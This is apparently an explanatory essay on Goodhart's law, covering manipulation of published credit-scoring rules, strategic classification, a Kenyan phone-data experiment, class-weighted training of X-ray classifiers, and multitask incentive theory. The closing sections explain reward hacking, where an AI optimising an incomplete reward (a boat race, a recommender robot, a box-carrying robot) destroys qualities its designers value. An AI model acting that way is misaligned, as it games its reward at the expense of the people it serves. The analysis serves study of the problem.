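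Gamba and Hennessy then ask what happens if the lender publishes the coefficients from clean data and later re-estimates them from the manipulated data. If the covariate was unrelated to repayment in the clean data, with a slope of zero, the estimates stay the same. This holds even if the lender publishes some other slope and people cheat in response, because neither the covariate nor a borrower's private cost of cheating is related to repayment. If the clean slope was positive, the new intercept, the new slope or both must be lower to offset the Goodhart bias. Gamba and Hennessy call this a qualified version of Goodhart's law because it specifies which regularities will shift.

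Their numerical examples also complicate the search for manipulation in real data. Hennessy and Goodhart expected later regressions to find lower intercepts or lower slopes, but with quadratic costs, Gamba and Hennessy find that the intercept falls and the slope rises, so a researcher who looked only for lower slopes would miss the manipulation. The slope rises because weaker borrowers inflate their figures more, which narrows the differences between reported figures. If borrowers with true values of 0 and 1 report 0.5 and 1.3, a reported difference of 0.8 stands for a true difference of 1, and the estimated slope is 25 per cent steeper.

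The advice to encourage cheating comes from a version in which borrowers can cheat only by adding a fixed amount, say 0.2, to the covariate, and each borrower privately knows what that would cost. If half of them cheat, the lender cannot tell whether a reported 0.8 is really 0.8 or 0.6, but if all of them do, it can subtract 0.2 from every report. When the covariate strongly predicts repayment, the lender therefore does best to lower the intercept and publish a steeper slope than the one that fits unmanipulated data, so that even borrowers with high costs find cheating worthwhile. According to Gamba and Hennessy, if this gets everyone to cheat, the lender's predictions are as accurate as they would be if nobody could. When the covariate predicts repayment only weakly, the lender does better with a flatter slope that discourages nearly everyone from cheating.

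Under both policies the lender gains because borrowers behave alike. The advice to publish a steeper slope depends on a limit to how much anyone can add. It would backfire with the two firms at the start of this section, because a steeper slope widens the gap between them. Gamba and Hennessy find no such advantage when costs are quadratic, since the best model to publish is then numerically close to the one that repeated refitting would reach. A steeper slope also adds to the wasted effort that Hennessy and Goodhart described, because every borrower puts effort into manipulation.

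Gamba and Hennessy consider only borrowers, but lenders can also make old estimates inaccurate. They cite Rajan, Seru and Vig, who found that lenders who sell more of their loans have less reason to gather information about borrowers that is missing from the standard figures. Default rates are then higher than models fitted to earlier loans predict.

### Strategic classification and performative prediction

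*Strategic Classification* (2016), a computer science paper by Hardt and colleagues, assumes that people know the published classifier and change their data whenever the benefit of a favourable decision outweighs the money or effort the change takes. Hardt and colleagues look for the classifier that will be most accurate after people have responded.

Suppose a lender wants to approve firms with at least 5 units of true cash. Approval is worth 1 to a firm, and each unit it adds to its balance costs 0.5, so no firm will add more than 2. If the lender sets the cut-off at 7, firms with 5 or more will reach it and firms with less than 5 will not try. The lender makes every decision correctly, but firms with between 5 and 7 units have to spend money to get loans they already deserved.

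This solution also fails when firms face different costs. If some firms pay 0.25 per unit and others pay 1, a cut-off of 7 admits the first kind with 3 units and rejects the second kind with 5.5. No single cut-off treats both kinds correctly. Björkegren and colleagues point to a 2019 paper by Hu and others that allows for such differences and considers their effects on fairness.

Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a classifier close to the best is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. They also gave a fast algorithm for cases where the cost of moving from x to y is g(y) − f(x), or zero if that is negative. Economists disagree about whether this form covers quadratic costs, their usual case. Gamba and Hennessy write that it does not, whereas Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, write that it covers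 their own setting, which has quadratic costs and a linear rule.

Gamba and Hennessy seem to be right about the formula. Under costs of that form, moving one person from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 3 must cost the same in total as moving them from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2, as long as none of the moves is free, but the totals are 4 and 5 if the cost is half the square of the distance. The disagreement has little practical effect on Björkegren and colleagues, whose rule is simple enough to calculate in other ways.

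*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Hardt and colleagues, assumes only that the data depend in some way on the model in use, dropping the assumption that people are trying to get a better decision. A traffic forecast, for example, changes the traffic when drivers act on it. The theory distinguishes a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the smallest error after the data have shifted. In the lender's table, 0.68 is the stable slope and 0.59 is the optimal one. Gamba and Hennessy draw the same distinction, calling a stable model "Nash" and an optimal one "Stackelberg", after two kinds of game.

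Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if, roughly, a small change in the model shifts the data by a small enough amount. In the lender's example, retraining takes the slope from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually to 0.68. If the ease of cheating varied ten times as much between firms, the slope would instead go from 1 to 0.09, then back up to 0.92, and would end up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. It would alternate because firms inflate their balances when the slope is high, which makes the data look useless, and stop when the slope is low, which makes the data look reliable again.

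Björkegren and colleagues found the same alternation in their simulation when they retrained on only the latest data. Retraining on all the earlier data worked better, but it took over a thousand published rules to come close to the best rule.

Economists' models and the performative theory differ in how much they assume about people. Economists usually build a structural model of people's benefits and costs, in the spirit of the Lucas critique, and calculate the response before anyone publishes a rule. The performative theory makes weaker assumptions and covers more cases, but a developer who knows nothing about how people will respond has to publish models to find out. Strategic classification is closer to the economists' approach, since it also starts from people's benefits and costs.

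The two literatures cite each other to some extent. Gamba and Hennessy cite Hardt's 2016 paper, as Hennessy and Goodhart did, and Frankel and Kartik list Ball and the Kenya study among related work. Björkegren and colleagues cite both papers Hardt co-wrote, along with Hennessy and Goodhart's. They say computer scientists had shown in theory how to train a model to account for manipulation, but they know of no one before them who had built such a model and tested it on people who were really trying to manipulate it.

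### An app that paid people according to how they used their phones

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight had in mind Kenyan lenders that offer small loans through phone apps. The apps record how an applicant uses the phone and turn the record into a credit score. At the time of the study, about 27 per cent of adults in Kenya had such a loan outstanding. As borrowers learned which behaviour raised their credit limits, manipulation became common. Lenders keep their formulas secret to prevent this, but secrecy conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

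Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones, mainly by approaching people in public places around the city. At the centre, participants answered a survey, which gave the researchers the true values of the characteristics that the app would later predict. Participants who agreed then installed the app, called Smart Sensing, and kept it for about 16 weeks.

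The app ran in the background and recorded when people called and texted, which apps they used, where they were, their battery level, which wifi networks they joined and when their screens were on. It did not record what they said or wrote. From these records the researchers calculated more than 1,000 measures of behaviour, such as the number of texts a person sent in the evening.

Each Wednesday the app offered participants a new "challenge". In some weeks they received 50 Kenyan shillings, about half a US dollar, for doing nothing. These weeks showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid for one specific behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent after 6 p.m. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random. Most rates rewarded people for doing more of the behaviour, but some charged them for it. Total winnings could not exceed 1,000 shillings.

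The researchers used the random rates to measure how hard it was to manipulate behavior, which Hennessy and Goodhart had assumed the statistician knew. If people send many more texts when the rate goes up slightly, texts must be easy to fake. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about half a person more on average. Outgoing calls and texts were generally easier to fake than incoming ones, which depend on someone else. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple ones.

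The researchers also estimated that participants who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation about 10 per cent easier than the rest. Observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th. Participants therefore differed substantially in how easily they could manipulate, as people do in Frankel and Kartik's model.

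The researchers held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each measure, and discussed these methods with every participant. They compared this to hiring friendly hackers to look for security holes. Sharing the methods makes the test harder for the models and partly reproduces what borrowers would learn over a longer period.

### Two rules, hidden and disclosed

The researchers then trained two kinds of linear rule. The standard kind used Lasso to choose about three measures and assumed that behaviour would not change. The other kind used a procedure similar to the one Hennessy and Goodhart proposed in 2023, but with measured costs that vary between behaviours and people.

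The standard rule for income deducted about 5 shillings for every ten texts that a person sent, and added 1.4 for every ten texts received and 6.6 for every ten calls made, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026). These are final estimates, which differ slightly from the rule that participants faced. The corrected rule deducted only 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and had no separate term for incoming texts, but it deducted another 1.2 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening. It still added 5.3 for every ten calls.

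The researchers estimate that outgoing calls are about 14 times as hard to fake as outgoing texts, so the corrected rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on texts by four fifths. A person who sent 100 fewer daytime texts in a week would earn 50 shillings more under the standard rule but 10 more under the corrected one.

In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for instance, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a corrected rule, and to a hidden or a disclosed version. With a hidden rule, people knew only what the app was trying to guess. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn. Nobody who had seen the disclosed rule for a characteristic later faced a hidden one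 for the same characteristic.

People facing a hidden rule still had a reason to act, since they could guess that a high earner makes more calls. They couldn't tell the two kinds of hidden rule apart until payment, so the researchers pooled the behaviour of everyone who faced either one. The researchers could then calculate how much worse each rule performed once it was disclosed, which they call the cost of transparency.

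| Type of rule | Loss of performance after disclosure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Lasso) | 23% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected for manipulation | 9.3% | 4.2 points |

Switching to the corrected rule therefore reduced the cost of transparency by 59 per cent. These figures come from the 2025 draft; in the 2020 version, the loss for the corrected rule was about 8 per cent.

The standard error of the 59 per cent is 18.7 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly complete. The direction of the result seems secure, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who saw one kind of rule were better at cheating. However, the researchers analysed only the weeks in which a participant accepted the challenge and uploaded data on time. Participants saw their challenge only after accepting it, so the type of rule could not have affected who accepted,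 but it might have affected who uploaded.

The 9.3 per cent loss also means that the corrected rule was not manipulation-proof in Hennessy and Goodhart's sense, since it did worse after people responded than before. The researchers have made their titles more modest over the years, from "Manipulation-Proof" in 2020 to *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* in 2023 and "Manipulation-Robust" in 2025.

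Their model had predicted that the corrected rule would do better than this. For income, it predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's typical error by 8.5 per cent, from $3.57 to $3.88, and the corrected rule's by only 0.2 per cent. For intelligence, it predicted almost no loss for either rule. The comparison is rough because the losses in the field are averages over several characteristics, but it suggests that people responded more strongly than the model assumed, or in other ways. One possible reason is that the researchers could not measure precisely how paying for one behaviour affects another, and set all of these side effects to zero.

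### How far the result carries over to lending

The rules had little accuracy to lose. In the 2020 version, a three-measure Lasso rule explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in monthly income and 0.4 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores among people outside its training data. It explained 62 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity, but that is a summary of the same kind of data the rule used. Paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1 per cent larger than the income rule did when it was hidden. If disclosure reduced the accuracy of the income rules as much as it did on average, both were then less accurate than a flat payment.

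So the experiment is good evidence that a rule that accounts for manipulation suffers less from it than one that does not, but much weaker evidence that a disclosed rule based on phone data can be useful. A score that predicts loan repayment well might lose a larger or smaller share of its accuracy than the rules in the experiment did.

The study also did not observe any lending. Participants could win about $10 in a week, and the average payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But a borrower who fakes a credit score also has to decide whether to repay, and participants faced no equivalent decision. The study's outcomes, such as income and intelligence, came from a survey at the start and could not change in response to the rule. With a real loan, the behaviour a lender rewards might make a borrower more likely to repay. The researchers say their 2020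 model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome.

Each challenge lasted a week, but borrowers can study a lender's app for years and buy advice from others who have beaten it. The coaching at the start can only partly make up for this. The field experiment compared two simple linear rules. It did not test the more flexible models that real lenders may use, or a standard model retrained every few weeks, which is how companies usually respond to gaming. The case against retraining comes from the simulations.

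The researchers measure success by the policymaker's accuracy. Their method can account for the effort people spend on manipulation, as Hennessy and Goodhart's planner would want, but their comparison of hidden and disclosed rules counts only errors. In the income example, the corrected rule probably wasted less of people's time, because it rewarded them less for changing how many texts they sent.

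The approach is expensive because someone has to pay people to manipulate each behaviour before a lender knows what to correct for. The researchers therefore also tried asking people hypothetical questions about how much they would change their behaviour for money. The answers gave poor estimates of the costs, which hardly varied between behaviours that the experiment had found to be very different. Yet by the model's forecast, an income rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the improvement expected from using the experimental estimates. The forecasts for income were far from the average losses in the field, so a lender would be wise to test such a rule on real applicants before publishing it.

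## Autor and colleagues on why training on the human's objective can backfire

In the models of manipulated scores and in the Kenyan experiment, people respond to the incentives that a published rule creates. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same economics to a model in training. The engineer sets the incentives by choosing a loss function, and the model is the agent that responds to them. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, wrote this working paper with three economists who had already used theories of human learning to study algorithms.

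Autor and colleagues test what they call the aligned learning premise, the belief that training a model on the human's objective produces better performance on that objective. The premise fails in both of their applications.

### Two ways to allow for costly mistakes

A false alarm about pneumonia inconveniences a patient, but a missed case can be fatal. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should then act on any probability of pneumonia above 1 per cent, the point at which acting and not acting have the same expected harm.

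Engineers often build such a preference into the loss function. A standard loss for a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the model reports a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia for a patient who has it, the loss is 2.3. A weight of 99 on pneumonia cases raises that to 228, while an equally large error about a healthy patient still adds 2.3.

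Alternatively, engineers can train on the unweighted loss and apply the costs afterwards, by lowering the cut-off for a diagnosis from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. In theory the two methods are interchangeable. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine learning package, gives formulas for converting the same table of costs into either a cut-off or a weight. It adds that the theoretical weight may not always be suitable, and explains how to search for a better one.

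The figure of 99 came from the rarity of disease in the data as well as from medical ethics. According to Caplin, Martin and Marx's *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), the developers of a well-known system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays used a weight of about that size because only 1.27 per cent of their scans showed the disease. Without weights, a model can be right almost every time by calling everyone healthy. Working radiologists seem to give misses much less extra weight. Autor's lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2* (2026) report an estimate by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that radiologists at American veterans' hospitals act as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a cut-off of about 13 per cent.

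### The X-ray and image experiments

For the first application, Autor and colleagues took a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with automatically generated disease labels and kept the 91,324 that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. They trained a 121-layer neural network to predict the label. In separate versions, they gave pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (cloudy patches in the lungs) or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) 99 times the weight of any other label. In another version, they weighted every label by its rarity.

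The second application used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. The model was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which its makers had already trained on a larger set of images. It was nearly perfect on most categories, so the economists put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest one in each set, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

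They ran each training procedure five times, and the table shows the averages. For the models trained without weights, they used a formula to apply the weights to the predictions afterwards. They then scored both kinds of model on test images using the weighted loss, the measure used to train the weighted models. They also calculated what they call classification utility, which counts correct answers and gives more credit for the emphasised label.

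| Emphasised label | Weighted loss when trained with weights | Weighted loss when weights came afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
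| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

For pneumonia, training without weights did better in every run and after every pass through the training images. In every other case except infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs still beat the best weighted run. The improvement in decisions was smaller and less consistent, and the 27 per cent reduction for cats was in a loss that was already tiny.

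The pneumonia result also depends on few patients. About 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia, so the fifth of the data that the economists set aside for testing would contain roughly 55 cases. They repeated the training five times, which guards against chance variation in training, but less well against chance in which cases ended up in the test set.

Weighted training did beat one alternative, training without weights and leaving the predictions unadjusted. This may help explain why engineers trust the method, since anyone who compares the two will see an improvement.

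### Choosing and learning

Because a model has no desires, its "incentive" means how strongly training pushes for each change in its parameters, which depends on the shape of the loss function. Autor and colleagues describe the outcome as if the model first learned, by extracting a probability from the image, and then chose, by turning that probability into a report. They stress that a real network need not work in two steps.

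The weights have the intended effect on choosing. Take 100 scans that look alike to the model, 10 of which show pneumonia. If the model reports a probability p for all of them, the weighted loss is

−(99 × 10) log p − 90 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 990/1,080, or about 92 per cent. A true probability of 10 per cent therefore becomes a reported 92 per cent, and a model with the usual 50 per cent cut-off will flag every scan in the group, as it should.

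Real networks produce inflated scores in much this way. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained pneumonia detectors with different class weights and found that the scores exceeded the true rate by close to the predicted amount. Reversing the formula turned the scores back into accurate probabilities, so the inflation by itself does no harm to anyone who knows the weights.

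According to the economists, the weighted loss impairs learning. Suppose a faint feature divides the 100 scans into 50 with a 5 per cent chance of pneumonia and 50 with a 15 per cent chance. A model that picks up the feature changes its output from 10 per cent to 5 or 15 under the unweighted loss, and from 92 per cent to 84 or 95 under the weighted loss. If the two weights add up to 2, as they do when both are 1, using the feature reduces the average loss per scan by 0.0145 without weighting and by only 0.0029 with it. Weighted training therefore pushes the model about a fifth as hard towards using the feature.

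The effect varies with the probability. The last column below follows from a formula in Gans's *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with the weights again adding up to 2.

| True probability of pneumonia | Reported probability under 99-to-1 weights | Value of a small gain in knowledge, relative to unweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0 |
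| 10% | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

Once the report is close to 100 per cent, further knowledge hardly changes it, so the loss barely rewards such knowledge.

Autor's lecture slides pair this result with Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's study of radiologists. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would miss less of it. The researchers found that they missed more, which means that radiologists also differed in skill. Engineers add weights to make a model more cautious, but the experiments suggest that this can also make it less skilled.

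### How well the theory explains the results

If a model simply picked the best option from a fixed set of things it could learn, training on the weighted loss would always give the lowest weighted loss, at least on the training data. Caplin and colleagues call this the folk theory of machine learning. In earlier work they proposed that algorithms instead behave as if learning had a cost, so they learn less when the reward for learning is smaller. They call this cost a "pseudo-cost" because it need not match any real expense. It can come from ordinary programming choices, such as a rule that stops training when the loss no longer falls.

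The two-category version of the theory fits the X-ray result only loosely, because weighting raises the value of learning about scans with a probability of pneumonia below 1 per cent, and most scans presumably fall in that range when so few show the disease. Autor and colleagues note that the reward for learning is higher at extreme probabilities, and that weighting could be optimal where early learning is very easy. When three of them had trained a detector only to separate pneumonia from everything else, the loss from weighting was statistically significant but small. The losses were larger with many labels, where a heavy weight on one disease also makes it less important to tell the others apart. They infer that the problem grows with the complexity of the task, which is plausible but rests on few comparisons.

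Another, simpler explanation is statistical. The training images probably included about 190 cases of pneumonia, and a weight of 99 makes the model depend heavily on them, including their accidental features. Unweighted training relies more evenly on all the images. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, based on a classical result that unweighted regression is more precise when the errors all have the same variance. They reject it mainly because unweighted training would then have won even without the later adjustment, and it did not.

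That answer is not conclusive. An unweighted model reports 10 per cent where the weighted loss calls for 92, so its estimates need the adjustment however precise they are. Comparing the models on their own training images could separate the explanations. If weights weaken the incentive to learn, the weighted model should have learned less even about those images. If weights make learning noisier, it should fit them well and do badly on new ones. The reported results are all for test images, and the best pneumonia results came within the first ten of 40 epochs, which suggests that later training mostly fitted accidental features of the training images.

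The practical advice survives either way, because an engineer who adjusts the predictions afterwards benefits whether weighting discourages learning or makes it noisier.

### External and internal alignment

Autor and colleagues define two kinds of alignment. A loss function is externally aligned if the model it produces, combined with a decision rule, gives the human the highest expected utility. It is internally aligned if the model it produces does as well as possible on that same loss function. By these definitions, the 7.0 per cent reduction in weighted loss for pneumonia measures a failure of internal alignment, and the 5.8 per cent gain in classification utility measures a failure of external alignment.

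The terms sound like the "outer" and "inner" alignment that many AI safety researchers take from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, but they mean something else. For them, outer alignment is about whether the training objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment is about whether a trained model that pursues a goal of its own pursues that objective or another one. In the X-ray experiment, the objective is right by assumption and the network has no other goal. It has learned less than it could have, which most safety researchers would probably call a shortfall in capability.

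Autor and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with Hubinger, matching choosing to inner alignment and learning to outer alignment, although learning what an X-ray shows has little to do with whether the objective is the right one. They say they are not claiming that their classifiers are optimisers in Hubinger's sense. They start from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an aligned system tries to behave as its operators intend. A pneumonia detector that makes avoidable mistakes could meet that definition.

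### A good measure and a poor target

The paper does not mention Goodhart's law or cite Goodhart, Strathern or Campbell. Its language of two tasks recalls Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of incentives for jobs with several parts, but it does not cite them either. In discussing alignment, the economists quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and they argue that even the right purpose may not be enough.

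This separates their case from the usual examples of reward hacking. In the boat race, the score was a poor stand-in for finishing. In the X-ray experiment, the loss encodes the human's view of how bad each mistake is, yet the model trained on it scores badly on that same loss. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's notation, the proxy M equals the goal G with no error term, but optimising M directly still produces a worse M than an indirect method does.

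The weighted loss is still a good measure after engineers make it a target, so Strathern's sentence does not describe this case either. Autor and colleagues use the loss to show which model is better. It is a poor target because it guides training only weakly toward what is worth knowing. Davies's advice to target the thing itself therefore needs qualifying for machine learning, since a developer can know exactly what to aim for and still do better by training on something else.

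Among the older ideas, the Lucas critique is probably the closest. An engineer who has tested an unweighted model knows how many false alarms it raises for each case it catches at every cut-off. But that curve depends on the loss function, much as Lucas's relationship between inflation and unemployment depended on the policy, so the engineer can't assume that adding weights will merely select a different point on it. The reason differs from Lucas's, because nobody in the X-ray case changes their behavior in anticipation of anything.

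The experiment still relies on proxies. Automatically generated disease labels stand in for a doctor's diagnosis. The weighted loss is a smooth substitute for the decisions that the human cares about, and for pneumonia, the epoch with the lowest weighted loss did not always produce the best decisions. The comparison still holds these faults constant because both kinds of model were trained on the same labels.

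### Earlier research and replies

Computer scientists have studied unequal costs for decades under the name cost-sensitive learning. In 2001 Charles Elkan worked out the cut-offs and the equivalent weights, and conjectured that using costs in training might not perform much differently from using them in the decision. In 2002 Dragos Margineantu pointed out that adjusting for costs after training lets one model serve many different costs. If a hospital revises its cost ratio from 99:1 to 20:1, it only has to change the cut-off, whereas a weighted model has to be retrained. Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including costs at all matters more than whether this happens in training or in classification.

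The remedy in *Misaligned by Design* is therefore old. Autor and colleagues claim to be the first, as far as they know, to show that including costs in the training objective can make a model perform worse on that objective. They also add a formula that works for any number of categories and any table of costs.

No machine learning researcher seems to have published a direct reply. The most developed response is by another economist, Joshua Gans at the University of Toronto, who studies when Autor and colleagues' advice holds in general. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained without the human's preferences is at least as useful as one trained with them, for every decision that depends on its predictions. The main condition is that adding preferences to the loss reduces the value of extra knowledge at every probability.

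Whether 99-to-1 weights meet this condition depends on how the engineer scales them. Weights of 1 and 1/99 meet it, so they never raise the value of knowledge. Weights of 99 and 1 express the same preference, but they make a small gain in knowledge about a 10 per cent case worth nine times as much as under the unweighted loss. The scale matters because developers usually add a penalty for complexity, as in Ridge and Lasso, and a larger loss makes a fixed penalty less important. Autor and colleagues doubt that bigger weights would help in practice, because engineers would take proportionally smaller training steps.

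Gans also describes a case for weighted training. Without it, someone must correctly account for the harm of each kind of error afterwards, and a busy doctor who sees "10 per cent" may be reassured when the right cut-off is 1 per cent. If people find such thresholds hard to use, a model with the preference built in can lead to better decisions even though its predictions are less informative. This reason is weaker when software can make the adjustment before the doctor sees the result, as it did in the experiments.

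Recent machine learning papers are more favourable to weighting, though none tests the economists' claim. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how weights help with rare categories early in training. The model uses squared error, and the paper leaves performance on test data for future work. In the pneumonia experiment, which used a different loss and measured test performance, weighted training was behind from the first epoch.

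*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people who respond to a classifier by changing themselves, like the borrowers in strategic classification. The score it uses to evaluate models heavily penalises false positives. On one data set, after people had responded, an unweighted model produced about 2.5 true positives for every false one, and a weighted model about 80. This would contradict Autor and colleagues only if the unweighted model's cut-off had also been raised to reflect the costs. The ratio of 2.5 suggests that it had not been, although people's responses could have lowered the ratio.

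Autor and colleagues analyse only classification, not sequential decisions, fairness or data that change after training. They tested one network on X-rays and one on photographs, nearly always with weights of 99 to 1. The formula behind the table gives a much milder effect at the radiologists' implied ratio of 6.7 to 1, where a small gain in knowledge about a 50 per cent case keeps 45 per cent of its value, compared with 4 per cent at 99 to 1.

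Their remedy also needs a correct answer for each training example, so that the model can first learn accurate probabilities. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings have no label for whether an answer was truly helpful. Gans extends his analysis to this kind of training and finds that it improves results when the objective is stable and matches what people want. When users' aims differ, one fixed set of preferences makes the model less adaptable, and when the ratings measure quality poorly, the training can amplify their errors.

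## Reward hacking as an incentive problem

Autor and colleagues' engineer knows exactly how bad each mistake is. More often, developers want several things and can score only some of them. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) had already studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which asked how an employer should pay a worker when the employer can measure only part of the work. Writers on AI have since used their answer to explain reward hacking.

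### Paying for part of a job

Suppose a worker will give an employer 10 hours a day without any bonus, and divides them between producing more and producing well. The day's output is worth

√(hours on quantity × hours on quality)

On a flat wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and splits the hours evenly, as the employer asks. Output is then √(5 × 5) = 5. Suppose the employer, who can count the goods but cannot judge their quality, starts paying per item. An hour spent on quality earns nothing extra, so the worker spends all 10 hours on quantity and output falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. The bonus may also persuade the worker to stay two more hours, but output would still be √(12 × 0) = 0.

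A tiny bonus does as much damage as a large one, because the worker did not mind how the hours were split and any bonus is enough to shift them toward the measured part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured part is essential in this way, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage. Strong performance pay for the measured part can therefore be worse than none, even if the measure is accurate.

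Holmström and Milgrom used their multitask model to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodelling job on time, even though builders often finish late and the bonus would be easy to write into the contract. They argued that the bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy, detail and helpful advice, which can't be measured in a contract.

When the unmeasured part of a job is valuable but not essential, some performance pay may be worthwhile. If the measure is exact, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour spent teaching basic skills is worth 3, an hour spent teaching pupils to reason is worth 4, and test scores reflect only basic skills. If each extra hour on basics takes half an hour from reasoning, the best bonus is 3 − (½ × 4) =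 1. If it takes a whole hour, the best bonus is 3 − 4 = −1, which is a fine for good scores. A teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores drop, so in practice the school should pay a plain salary. If teaching basics made it easier to teach reasoning, the bonus should be higher than 3.

These results rely on the worker doing some work without incentive pay. Economists had usually assumed that nobody works without incentives, and they explained weak incentives by risk, since workers dislike pay that depends on a noisy measure. Holmström and Milgrom kept risk in their model but added that pay also directs workers' attention. A footnote in their paper extends the model to workers who can inflate the measure. If inflating it wastes resources, the employer must weigh that waste against the extra work the bonus brings, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's planner does.

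### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this model to AI. It was part of a broader comparison in which they treated a reward function as a contract with a machine.

A complete contract would state what each side owes in every possible circumstance, but real contracts have gaps. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 probably does not write down what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Drafters overlook some circumstances, find others too expensive to cover, and leave out whatever a court could not verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons for gaps in rewards. Designers overlook something, save engineering time, or want a quality that no known technique can train for. They call faulty rewards "routine,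 predictable, and largely unavoidable", and their opening example is OpenAI's boat race.

They apply the multitask model to cases where a designer sees one task but there are really several. A robot sent for coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. A self-driving car must arrive quickly and also accommodate other drivers, which is harder to reward than speed. They conclude that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, so that the unreliable reward for cooperation has some effect, and that in some cases designers should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

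Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it because courts and other people would penalise breaking it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with the same reward ignores the vase. They conclude that AI systems need some way to consult the unwritten rules that people rely on. They propose this as a research agenda and do not test it on a trained system. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which builds its own principal-agent model of language models, calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper "mostly a conceptual framework".

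Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a later, more mathematical treatment in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They suppose that a person cares about several qualities of the world, which compete for limited resources, and that a robot's reward includes only some of them. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation website values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer wants to maximize the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality.

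Suppose the site starts with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18. The robot might first raise revenue and engagement enough to reach 4, 5, 5 and 5, which brings the total to 19 and pleases the designer. But it keeps improving the rewarded pair until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The reward has then risen from 6 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to the same number. The best possible result was 5 for each quality, a total of 20. Rewarding a different pair would only change which qualities fall to zero.

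In this version, the neglected qualities cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if these qualities can fall far enough, any fixed reward that omits something the person values eventually makes the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof requires that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain in revenue requires giving up more and more of something else.

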